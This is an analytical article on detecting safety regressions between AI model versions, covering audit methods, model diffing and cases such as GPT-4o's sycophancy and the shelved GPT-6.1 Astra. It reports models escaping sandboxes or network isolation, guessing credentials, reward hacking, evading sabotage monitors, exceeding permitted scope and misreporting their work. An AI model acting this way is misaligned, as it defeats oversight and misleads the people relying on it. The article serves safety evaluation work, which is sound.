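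Such a comparison requires equal search effort. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of eliciting a certain failure from either version, 100 attempts on the old version will find it 39% of the time, and 500 attempts on the new version will find it 92% of the time. A developer who tests the new version more thoroughly will therefore tend to find apparent regressions. Running the same number of sessions on each version doesn't guarantee equal effort, because one of Anthropic's sessions can contain dozens of separate conversations, and an auditor may make more attempts against a version that refuses more. Using the same total number of attempts or the same total computing power for each version would be fairer.

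A failure in external testing of Fable 5.1 shows why the old version needs the same search. In one of thousands of trials, the model exploited a sandbox flaw to read files outside the sandbox. When the testing partner searched its earlier results, it found that Fable 5 had done the same. The partner had fixed the flaw before testing Opus 5, so Anthropic could not say what that model would have done.

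The auditor also has to stay the same between releases. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) gave identical scenarios to four auditor models in *Bloom*, a companion tool to Petri that measures one chosen behavior. One target model had hidden instructions to become increasingly peppy during a conversation. With GPT-5 as auditor, the scores of this target and an ordinary model differed by only about one point on a ten-point scale, compared with about six points with the other auditors. A tester who switched to GPT-5 between two releases would have seen a large improvement even if the model's behavior had not changed.

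An old auditor may be too weak to find what a more capable model can do, so keeping one indefinitely is not a good solution. Anthropic checked some of its training environments with older models, which missed loopholes that Mythos 5.1 later found. These weaker models found more loopholes when given much more computing time. When a tester adopts a stronger auditor, running it on both model versions keeps the comparison fair.

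Petri 2.0's more realistic scenarios reduced voiced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, but they also changed other scores. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because they overlooked opportunities for misbehavior that had become less conspicuous. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The share of audit transcripts that passed for real ones in a comparison rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly. The effect of realism seems to depend on the behavior being tested.

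Using the same auditor and judge for both versions cancels out some of the judge's bias. In the first Petri study, Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favored models from their own family. This bias matters less when comparing two Claude versions than when comparing Claude with GPT, unless the judge also recognizes one version's style more readily.

An average score can still hide a serious change. If two of 4,100 sessions go from a score of 1 to a score of 10, the average rises by only 0.004, so people need to read the worst transcripts from both versions. The audit also has few examples of some situations, and Anthropic lists very long tasks, groups of interacting agents, languages other than English and impossible tasks among its blind spots. Mythos 5, which reviewed a draft of the assessment, criticized the thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviors. Anthropic replied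 that some behaviors are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterize.

### Turning a finding into a fixed test

When an audit produces a single alarming transcript, the tester needs to find out whether the failure recurs. This is difficult with Petri. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that, by default, Petri's auditor invents the data, the user's replies and even the software around the target differently in each run. If the failure disappears in a second run, the model may have behaved differently or the situation may have changed. The tester can distinguish between these by holding the environment constant when repeating the session.

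The finished test should usually preserve the situation but leave out the target's earlier replies, because they came from one version and another version might never have written them. Anthropic notes this problem with continuing sessions recorded from other models. The tester can then run the test on both versions and add it to the regression suite.

Anthropic's reviewers noticed that some computer-use tasks in training showed a login screen without giving the model valid credentials. These tasks rewarded Mythos 5.1 for guessing a password. Anthropic then built a test from environments that had not shown this problem in training, and ran it on Mythos 5.1 and its other production models. Every model tried to guess or otherwise obtain credentials in every task. Earlier tests had missed this failure, but the result gave no evidence of a regression.

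Bloom automates part of the step from discovering a behavior to measuring it. A researcher describes a behavior, and Bloom defines what counts as an example, generates scenarios, uses an agent to run them with the target model, and scores the results. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* now runs the generated scenarios through Petri's auditor and judge. Gupta and colleagues recommend using Petri to discover a behavior and Bloom to measure how consistently it appears across many scenarios. The resulting rate measures how often the behavior appears in Bloom's scenarios, not in ordinary use.

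Bloom's validation compared ordinary models with the same models given hidden instructions to show ten different quirks. With 50 sessions per model, Bloom distinguished the two for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the instructed one. In a separate comparison with human labels on 40 transcripts, the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86.

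Deliberate quirks are easier to detect than most regressions. Bloom's published suites have 100 sessions each, with three suites per model and behavior, but detecting a rise in failure rate from 5% to 10% with 80% power would take about 430 independent scenarios per version. Bloom generates new scenarios in each run unless the researcher fixes them, and even a fixed scenario can lead to different conversations. Its static mode, which sends identical single prompts to every model, allows a cleaner comparison but omits the longer interactions in which many failures arise.

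### Sampling realistic examples of a rare failure

An auditor's transcript shows one way to produce a failure, often an elaborate one. An engineer may also want to know how the failure would typically look in use. If *p*(*y*) is the probability that the model produces a transcript *y*, and *S* is the set of transcripts that show a certain behavior, the ideal sample comes from

*p*(*y* | *S*) = *p*(*y*) / *p*(*S*), for *y* in *S*.

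This distribution, called the behavior posterior, contains only transcripts with the behavior and keeps their relative probabilities. A tester can sample from it exactly by running the model until the behavior appears, but this takes 1/*p*(*S*) attempts per example on average. If the behavior appears in 1 of 100,000 transcripts on average, collecting a hundred examples would take about ten million attempts.

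In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared methods that try to do this with less computation. They sampled 50 million short answers from a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to each of 20 real user prompts. From these billion answers, they built 21 tasks around behaviors that a simple text search can recognize, such as swearing or switching to Chinese characters. The probabilities of these behaviors ranged from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

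Each method builds a sampler that must show the behavior in at least 10% of its answers. The benchmark counts the computation needed to build the sampler and measures two kinds of error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares probability distributions. Both errors are zero for a perfect sampler. Forward divergence is high when the sampler misses kinds of answers that the original model would produce, and reverse divergence is high when the sampler produces answers that the original model would almost never give.

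No method was accurate with only a small number of model runs. Methods without training, such as writing a system prompt that asks for the behavior, stopped improving after about 100,000 runs. The simplest training method, supervised fine-tuning on genuine examples of the behavior, caught up after about a million runs and kept improving. None of the more elaborate training methods from earlier research beat it. One had a slightly lower reverse divergence at its largest number of runs, but the difference was smaller than the standard error.

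One task was to generate answers containing swearing to a question about an idiom. Swearing occurred in about one in 18,000 answers. Fine-tuning used 3.7 million runs, enough to collect roughly 200 genuine examples. Its forward divergence was 3.1, so a typical genuine example was about 22 times less likely under the sampler than under the true distribution. Choosing the best of several system prompts took only 19,000 runs, but its divergence was 25.1, which made a typical genuine example about 80 billion times less likely. Steering, which alters the model's activations, had a divergence of 50, the benchmark's cap, and its sample answer was mostly gibberish.

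These results also affect estimates of a rare failure's probability made by importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues used with altered activations. Xun and colleagues found that samplers closer to the true distribution gave more accurate estimates. They also tried training-free methods on models of about 30 billion parameters and again found high divergences. Every method did worse on two harmful or deceptive behaviors that a judge model had to identify than on the main tasks.

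PosteriorBench uses fixed prompts, so it doesn't test whether a method can find the input that triggers a behavior. The same mathematics could cover this if a simulated user wrote the prompts, because the samples would then include the prompts that led to the behavior. For now, a tester who finds a very rare failure in a new version has no reliable way to get representative examples of it without a lot of computation.

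### Comparing the models' internals

Model diffing compares the activations of two models, which are the numbers that each network computes as it processes text. It can point to a change before anyone has seen the resulting behavior. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use a crosscoder, a small network that learns a shared vocabulary for both models' activations. The procedure has five steps:

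1. Run the same text through both models and record the activations at one layer.
2. Train the crosscoder to rebuild both sets of activations from a dictionary of features, using only a few features at a time. Each feature has one direction in the old model's activations, *d*(old), and another in the new model's, *d*(new).
3. Compare the lengths of the two directions with *R* = ‖*d*(new)‖ / (‖*d*(new)‖ + ‖*d*(old)‖). A value near 0.5 indicates a shared feature, a value near 1 a possible addition, and a value near 0 a possible loss.
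4. Read the passages that activate an unusual feature most strongly, and propose a description of it.
5. Strengthen or weaken the feature while the model answers questions, and check whether its behavior changes as the description predicts.

Training a crosscoder favors shared features because they help rebuild both models' activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model. They compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and found a feature in the OpenAI model for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference they hadn't known about. Weakening the feature stopped these refusals, and strengthening it made the model refuse even to give a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe, on copyright grounds.

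These were unrelated models, not successive versions. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) studies a case closer to an update, in which fine-tuning changes one narrow behavior. Such a change contributes so little to the total activations that an ordinary crosscoder tends to miss it. The paper's version adds a penalty for failing to predict the difference between the two models, and allows only non-shared features to make that prediction. The researchers also had each model answer 100,000 general prompts and ran both models over all the answers, which amplifies small differences without requiring anyone to know which behavior changed.

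They tried this on ten models of 1 to 9 billion parameters that researchers had trained to believe false facts, conceal a word, give harmful answers or acquire a hidden preference. For each model, they examined only the three features ranked most specific to the fine-tuned version. In all ten, they found features that changed the trained behavior when strengthened or weakened. In one misaligned model, a feature responded to apologies and statements such as "cannot comply", which suggests that the method can detect changes related to refusals. An existing method that doesn't learn a dictionary of features performed about as well.

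This shows that model diffing can recover a known change, which is easier than finding an unknown one. The researchers knew what each model had learned, so they could recognize the right feature. By default, they trained the crosscoder on the fine-tuning data as well, although leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively. A commercial update changes many behaviors at once, usually in a much larger model, so the three highest-ranked features might all concern writing style.

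False differences are another problem. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) identified two flaws in the original training objective that can make a feature appear unique to the fine-tuned model when it isn't. Later crosscoders, including the two described here, limit the number of active features differently to reduce this problem. But Jiralerspong and Bricken found that most features their method flagged did not correspond to meaningful differences in behavior. Some features had a clear meaning, but strengthening or weakening them had no consistent effect on the model's answers. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to produce leads that other tests then check.

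The results also vary by chance between training runs. In three runs with different random starting points, a broad feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party appeared every time in Alibaba's Qwen model, but a feature for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama model appeared in only two of the three. So if a single run finds no lost feature, the disposition may still have changed. The method also struggled in preliminary comparisons of a base model with its fine-tuned version, the setting that Delta-Crosscoder was designed for.

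Both crosscoder studies looked at a middle layer, so they could miss a routing failure like the one Guo and colleagues described, which arises in the last layers. A developer looking for lost refusals would need to compare late layers too.

Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have caught the excessive flattery in an April 2025 GPT-4o update, but they did not test this. No developer appears to have reported approving, delaying or changing a release because of model diffing. Anthropic came closest when it used model diffing to track how evaluation awareness emerged during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. Anthropic also examined Mythos 5.1's internals and found unvoiced evaluation awareness and cases of knowing fabrication, similar to problems in earlier models.

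## Regressions that reached users

Regressions have still reached users despite the pre-release searches described so far. Sometimes the developer had no test for the behavior. Sometimes a test showed the regression and the developer released the model anyway. In other cases, people outside the company compared the versions.

### Behavior that no release test covered

OpenAI published two accounts of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o within about a week of the rollout, which makes this the most fully documented case. According to the longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could affect users' mental health and make them emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

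The update combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, changes to ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. OpenAI tests many such changes separately and then combines them into one model. Each of these had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. Such ratings can favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

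Changes that are harmless individually can cause harm when combined. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, and three new signals each score the flattering answer 0.4 points higher. If each new signal gets 15% of the total weight, adding one leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.85 × 0.3 − 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.195 points. Adding all three puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.45 × 0.4 − 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.015 points, so training now rewards flattery. The real update also included fresher data, which is not a reward signal, but the same kind of interaction is possible.

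OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined model, which ran it on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those that tested behavior. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also checked answers to high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. It used its tests for hallucination and deception more to follow progress than to stop a launch. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

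OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The test group seemed to like it. A larger test would probably have given the same result with more confidence, because people often enjoy being flattered. OpenAI's measures included the rate of thumbs-up ratings, which it had also just used to train the model. To that extent, the test checked whether training had achieved its aim and couldn't show that the aim was wrong.

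The only warning before launch came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said the model felt slightly off, but their concerns were mainly about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results and satisfied users and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

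OpenAI does not report how often testers have doubts about updates that turn out fine, so it is hard to judge how wrong the decision to release this update looked at the time. Suppose one update in twenty is harmful, and testers have doubts about 80% of the harmful ones and 20% of the others. Then only about 17% of the updates they doubt are harmful. That is too low to justify abandoning every such update, but high enough to spend a few days finding out what bothers the testers and writing prompts to measure it.

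The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours to complete.

Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives a rate of sycophantic answers for the old or new version, so the size of the change is unknown. The shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, puts ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, so a very large number of people could have encountered the change. One user reported on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medication, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

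OpenAI at first blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback. It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, to train models explicitly against sycophancy and to let users choose among several personalities. The longer account, a few days later, announced changes to the release process:

- Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can now block a launch, even if the evidence is only a proxy measurement or a tester's judgment and the A/B tests look good.
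- OpenAI will add sycophancy evaluations to the release process and improve its other behavior tests.
- Some updates will go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

A sycophancy test protects only against a repeat of this failure, so allowing a tester's judgment to block a launch matters most for failures nobody has thought of yet. For a GPT-5 update in October 2025, OpenAI added a test of whether the model encourages unhealthy emotional dependence, and used it to compare the new default version with the one from August. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies that don't involve suicide to the standard safety tests for future releases. The emotional reliance test checks for content that OpenAI's policies disallow, so it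 may still miss milder flattery.

An update can cause a regression without changing the model. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on X. In an explanation that month, xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot and said that the underlying language model was not the cause. According to xAI, outdated code had made Grok's replies susceptible to extremist views in users' posts for about 16 hours. The company removed the code and restructured the system. If this explanation is right, a regression suite run on the model alone would not have caught the regression. Testers would have had to run the whole product, with extremist posts in the thread that the bot was answering.

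### Losses that a test showed before release

A developer can also find a safety regression in its own tests and accept it. TechCrunch reported in May 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on Google's automated safety tests, by 4.1% on text prompts and 9.6% on prompts with images. Google attributed the drops partly to false positives, but acknowledged that the newer model, which was better at following instructions, sometimes produced forbidden content when a user explicitly asked for it.

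The two percentages are hard to interpret without the violation rates behind them. If they are percentage points, a rise of 4.1 could mean that the violation rate doubled from 4.1% to 8.2%, or that it went from 40% to 44.1%. False positives can explain part of a drop only if the grader made more of them on the new model than on the old one.

OpenAI's tests for users under 18, whose results it first published on August 6, 2026, provide a more recent example. The tests use some of the company's most difficult prompts from real use and apply stricter rules than those for adults, such as on romantic roleplay and on presenting the chatbot as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI rated 98.4% of GPT-5.6 Luna's responses acceptable on sexual content and 92.7% on emotional reliance. The model was the new default for ChatGPT's free users and for subscribers to Go, a cheaper paid plan.

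On October 7, OpenAI moved both groups to GPT-6 Luna. The system card for that release, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), again has a section on users under 18. A secondhand account of the card gives GPT-6 Luna 90.4% on sexual content and 73.4% on emotional reliance. The account's August scores match OpenAI's August card, which is some reason to trust it, but anyone relying on its October scores, or on the replies it attributes to OpenAI, should check them against the new card.

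If the figures are right, the failure rate rose from 1.6% to 9.6% on sexual content and from 7.3% to 26.6% on emotional reliance. The sample-size formula gives about 130 prompts per version to detect the first rise with 80% power, and about 55 to detect the second. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation unless the test sets are very small.

According to the same account, OpenAI replied that the test cases are hard, that the emotional reliance test is oversensitive to nicknames, and that the scores leave out an extra filter. The difficulty of the cases explains why scores are low, but not why the new version scored lower than the old one. It does limit what can be inferred from the scores about ordinary use. In its August card, OpenAI warns against reading them as estimates of how often these failures occur, so the 26.6% does not mean that a quarter of teenagers' conversations with GPT-6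 Luna encourage dependence.

A new version with a friendlier manner might use nicknames more often and lose points without doing any harm. But this would explain the whole drop in emotional reliance only if at least 19.3 of every 26.6 failures, or 73%, were such false alarms. Blind human review of the failed responses from both versions would show how many were.

A filter could make up for the loss on sexual content, which a separate program can recognize and block. It would have to stop 83% of GPT-6 Luna's unacceptable responses to match an unfiltered GPT-5.6 Luna. The older model had protections too, since OpenAI's August card already describes safeguards that limit what teenagers see. Emotional reliance is probably harder to filter, because it can develop over a long conversation in which no single message looks objectionable. Both category rates got worse on these figures, and only a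 test of the complete product could show whether teenagers were as well protected as before.

Three weeks later, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna again to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the October 29 version made more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six measures, though fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI released it to free and Go users and to people who use ChatGPT without logging in. Plus and Pro subscribers get it only after they reach their message limit.

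Scores also fell on HealthBench, which is OpenAI's test of medical answers, and on its variants. In the following table, the October scores come from Infobae and the August scores from OpenAI's August card. All scores include a correction for answer length.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Luna, August | GPT-6 Luna, October 7 | GPT-6 Luna, October 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 53.3 | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 28.7 | 27.2 | 22.8 |
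| HealthBench Consensus | 94.8 | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 44.1 | 48.2 | 47.4 |

The MentalHealthBench score fell from 51.73 to 48.68 between the two October versions. The standard error for the later version is about 0.97. If the earlier version has a similar standard error and the two scores are independent, a drop this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

Shorter answers don't fully explain the lower HealthBench score. The average answer shrank from 3,361 to 2,970 characters, but the score is already corrected for length. If OpenAI corrected the October scores the same way as the August ones, the uncorrected score fell by about 4.5 points, and the correction removed about half of that drop.

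The decline looks worse with the August column included, as HealthBench fell by 5.1 points over two updates. However, comparisons between separate cards are less reliable, and the first drop appears only after scores are corrected for answer length. Before correction, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 50.7 with answers averaging 1,567 characters, and the October 7 version would have scored about 58.5 with much longer answers. Whether the October 7 version was worse than its predecessor on HealthBench therefore depends on how much a reader minds long answers, but the October 29 version was worse than the October 7 version either way.

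OpenAI intended the shorter answers and the change in tone, but presumably not the additional errors, so the errors are a regression. Some of them may be worth accepting in exchange for less flattery, the update's main benefit, given the harm that flattery did in 2025. Readers can't judge this trade from the published evidence, because OpenAI's release note has no comparative results on flattery, according to the technology site Mixed, whose criticism Infobae reports. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI had promised to disclose the drawbacks of incremental updates, and it did so here.

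### Losses that outsiders measured

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, published in 2023 by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, made many people aware that a model can change under the same name. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks, including 100 sensitive questions that the models were supposed to refuse. GPT-4 answered 21% of these questions in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. GPT-4's improvement is well beyond chance. The evidence that GPT-3.5 got worse is weaker, with a *p*-value of about 0.10 in an unpaired exact test.

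The study became better known for a result on prime numbers. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing primes fell from 97.6% to 2.4% on a test that contained only primes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then showed that the March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite, so neither was checking. When Chen and his colleagues added composite numbers to the test, accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. A safety suite that contains only harmful requests has the same weakness, because a version that refuses everything would pass it.

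A more recent outside test covered ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on August 18, 2026. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users* explains that teenagers use the regular ChatGPT with additional protections, which switch on when a user's stated, verified or predicted age is under 18. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit, had its Youth AI Safety Institute test the product with more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. It published the results on October 7 and rated the product an "unacceptable risk".

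For the mental health part of the test, the institute wrote 390 prompts. Three child psychiatrists decided that 201 of them called for a crisis response, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. The table shows how ChatGPT answered those 201. The figures are Engadget's, except for the row on any medical resource, which comes from Raj's *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*. The *p*-values treat the two sets of answers as independent.

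| The response… | Before launch | After launch | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% | 0.03 |
| Named a specific professional | 68% | 58% | 0.04 |
| Gave any medical resource | 77% | 74% | 0.48 |
| Suggested a trusted adult | 87% | 94% | 0.02 |

The drop in hotline referrals probably reflects a real change, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 19 percentage points. None of the four measures meets the threshold of 0.0125 set by a Bonferroni correction. A paired comparison might give stronger evidence if the institute used the same prompts both times. The number of responses with a hotline fell by about 20. If responses gained or lost a hotline on no more than about 55 prompts in total, McNemar's test would give a *p*-value below 0.0125. If the two sets of answers were unrelated, about 80 would have changed, and pairing would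 not help.

The difference between 77% and 74% could easily be chance. It corresponds to about six prompts, and would be significant under McNemar's test only if almost no prompts had changed in the other direction. That doesn't establish that ChatGPT for Teens was as good as its predecessor at recommending some kind of medical help, because with 201 prompts, an unpaired comparison can reliably detect only a drop of about 13 points from 77%. Detecting a three-point drop would take about 3,200 prompts.

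News reports emphasized that ChatGPT for Teens had missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals it should have made. That matches the 26% of responses with no medical resource, but the figure was already 23% before launch, so most of the misses came from a weakness that predated the new mode. They are just as serious for a teenager in danger. Tom Siegel, the institute's director, said in Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) that the chatbot should provide crisis resources every time.

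Training the model to direct teenagers to people they trust may also partly explain the decline in hotline referrals. According to OpenAI's August card, the model should encourage teenagers who may need support to connect with parents, teachers, counselors and other trusted people. Advice to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%, possibly displacing hotline numbers. The gain does not excuse the loss, since a response can include both, and a teenager whose parents are part of the problem needs the hotline number more.

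The comparison can't show which change caused the decline. OpenAI replaced the default model for all ChatGPT users on August 6, twelve days before ChatGPT for Teens launched. If the institute collected its baseline before then, the results combine the effects of the new model and the new teen protections. This hardly matters to a parent, because the product changed either way, but an engineer would need to run the new model with and without the teen protections to know what to fix.

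OpenAI's own tests in August found no decline in this area. GPT-5.6 Luna and the last version of GPT-5.5 Instant both scored 97.7% on self-harm prompts for users under 18. These scores don't necessarily conflict with the findings of the institute, which checked whether responses included help such as a hotline number. OpenAI's general content tests check that a response contains nothing its policies disallow. If the under-18 test works the same way, a kind and harmless answer can pass without a hotline number.

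OpenAI disputed the institute's findings. In a statement to the Los Angeles Times, reported in *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, it argued that most of the testing may have begun and ended before parental controls were fully activated, which would make the findings inaccurate. OpenAI told the institute that parent and teen accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. The institute replied that only some of its accounts were within that window. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, the institute had also confirmed with OpenAI before testing that the teen features were fully launched.

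The objection is valid for part of the report. The institute linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts, disclosed suicidal intent, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, and received no alert. If alerts need three hours to become active, a test that ends within an hour of linking the accounts can't measure how well they work afterwards. But it does show that a parent who links an account during a crisis can't rely on alerts that day. In its broader tests, which included accounts linked for longer, the institute received four alerts, some hours or days after the first serious disclosure. There are no comparable results from before the launch, so these results show that the alerts failed, but not that they got worse.

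The three-hour delay is a much weaker explanation for the hotline figures, because hotline numbers appear in the chatbot's own responses and the teen protections depend on the user's age, not on a link to a parent. Even if some accounts had been tested with the new protections inactive, their results should have resembled those from before the launch. That would have made the measured decline too small, unless the new model or ordinary variation caused the decline.

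The OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute. The institute told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI reviewed a draft for factual accuracy but had no say over the findings. The institute asked OpenAI to stop marketing the product and keep known teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests confirm that the protections work. Adam's Law, which will govern crisis referrals in California, takes effect in July 2027.

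OpenAI moved free users to GPT-6 Luna on the day the report came out, so the figures for those users describe a model they no longer had. Outsiders can get current figures sooner by running the report's 201 prompts as a regression suite after every announced update.

### Why these cases are not a representative sample

A regression becomes known only if someone notices or measures it and then makes it public. Users noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy within days because it appeared in everyday conversations and was easy to share in a screenshot. A version that gave slightly worse advice to people with eating disorders would affect far fewer conversations, and most of those people would have no earlier answer to compare it with. The known regressions that were discovered without a test are therefore mostly conspicuous ones.

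OpenAI appears often in this record partly because it publishes detailed comparisons and has very many users. Its August card notes a possible regression in how GPT-5.6 Luna handles extremist prompts with images, with a score of 93.0% compared with 98.2% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI said the result had low statistical significance, and hardly anyone outside the company would have found it. Ranking developers by known regressions can penalize those that disclose more. For example, if two developers each release 20 regressions and outsiders find one in ten of the undisclosed ones, a developer that discloses half of its regressions will have 11 known cases, and one that discloses none will have two.

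Published effects also tend to be too large. With 201 prompts per version and rates like those for hotline referrals, a decline has to reach almost nine percentage points to be statistically significant. If the true decline is five points, only about one test in five will find a significant decline, and those declines will average about 11 points. If only the significant results attract attention, readers will see a regression more than twice its real size. Repeating the test with fresh samples corrects this, but a product that changes every few weeks may not stay the same long enough.

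A list of regressions that reached users omits those that developers found and fixed before release, such as the weaker jailbreak resistance OpenAI observed in its GPT-6.2 models, so nobody can use it to calculate what share of regressions testing prevents. Two independent searches of the same release would give a rough estimate of how many remain undiscovered. Suppose a developer finds 20 regressions and outsiders find 10, five of which are also on the developer's list. The outsiders have found a quarter of the developer's 20. If they have also found a quarter of all the regressions, the total is about 40, of which 15 are still undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the same easy cases.

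## What developers do when a test finds a regression

A developer that finds a regression before release can withhold the new version, retrain it, add a filter, restrict who may use it, or release it and disclose the regression. After release, the developer can also restore the old version.

### The options and their costs

| Response | What the developer needs to know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
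| Withhold | The version fails a standard | Delay, and users miss its improvements |
| Retrain | What caused the loss | Computing time and another full round of tests |
| Add a filter | How many of the new version's own failures it stops | Some harmless requests fail |
| Restrict access | Which users are likely to do harm | Legitimate users lose a tool |
| Release and disclose | The remaining risk is acceptable | Users bear that risk |
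| Roll back | The old version is safer overall and still available | The update's gains, and harm already done |

Withholding the new version requires the least knowledge, since a failed non-inferiority test is reason enough. But it protects only the public, and only partly. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reports that most of the recent incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems happened during companies' internal evaluations. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that in September 2026 a research model at OpenAI got around its network isolation, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI later said that the pause had hurt its competitive position, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

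Retraining can remove the fault, but it can also weaken something else, so engineers have to rerun the whole suite. Retraining also makes the test that found the problem unreliable as a check on the fix, so they need new variants of it.

A filter is quicker to add. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activations and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. The company acknowledged that such measures get in the way of harmless users, and it let them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing needed for monitoring during development at 20%.

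Restricting access works when the danger comes from a few users the developer can identify. Anthropic at first offered Claude Mythos only to approved organizations. Restricting access does not help when a regression, such as flattery, harms the users themselves.

A developer may release a model and disclose the regression, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without its monitors noticing. It defended the release by arguing that these findings came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that the model broke safety restrictions less often overall. However, some of the evidence that it broke fewer restrictions came from the monitors themselves.

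To roll back an update, a developer needs the old weights, system prompt and filters, and enough servers to run them. A rollback also brings back every fault the update had fixed, and it happens only after users have had the update for a while, as with GPT-4o. Suppose an update adds one harmful conversation in 10,000 to a product with a million conversations a day. If the developer takes three days to notice and one to restore the old version, the update causes about 400 harmful conversations. Releasing it to 1% of users first would reduce the harm to one conversation a day, but with so few cases the developer would probably take much longer to notice.

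### GPT-6.1 Astra: better at finishing, worse at staying in bounds

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, a month after GPT-6 Astra. It shelved the release on September 28, the day before its developer conference, because the model had not met the company's safety and alignment standards in internal tests.

GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at completing complex tasks without human help and at writing text, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was also less likely to give up when a task became hard, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness".

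Two other dispositions had worsened. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model went beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking back, for instance by using external tools and services when this could be unsafe. The model also didn't always tell testers accurately what it had and hadn't done. Each failure makes the other more serious, because a user who never learns that an agent used someone else's service can't undo the damage.

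Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on reporting its work. The published accounts don't specify the bar or include any scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the model failed narrowly, or whether OpenAI would have released it if its predecessor had been worse.

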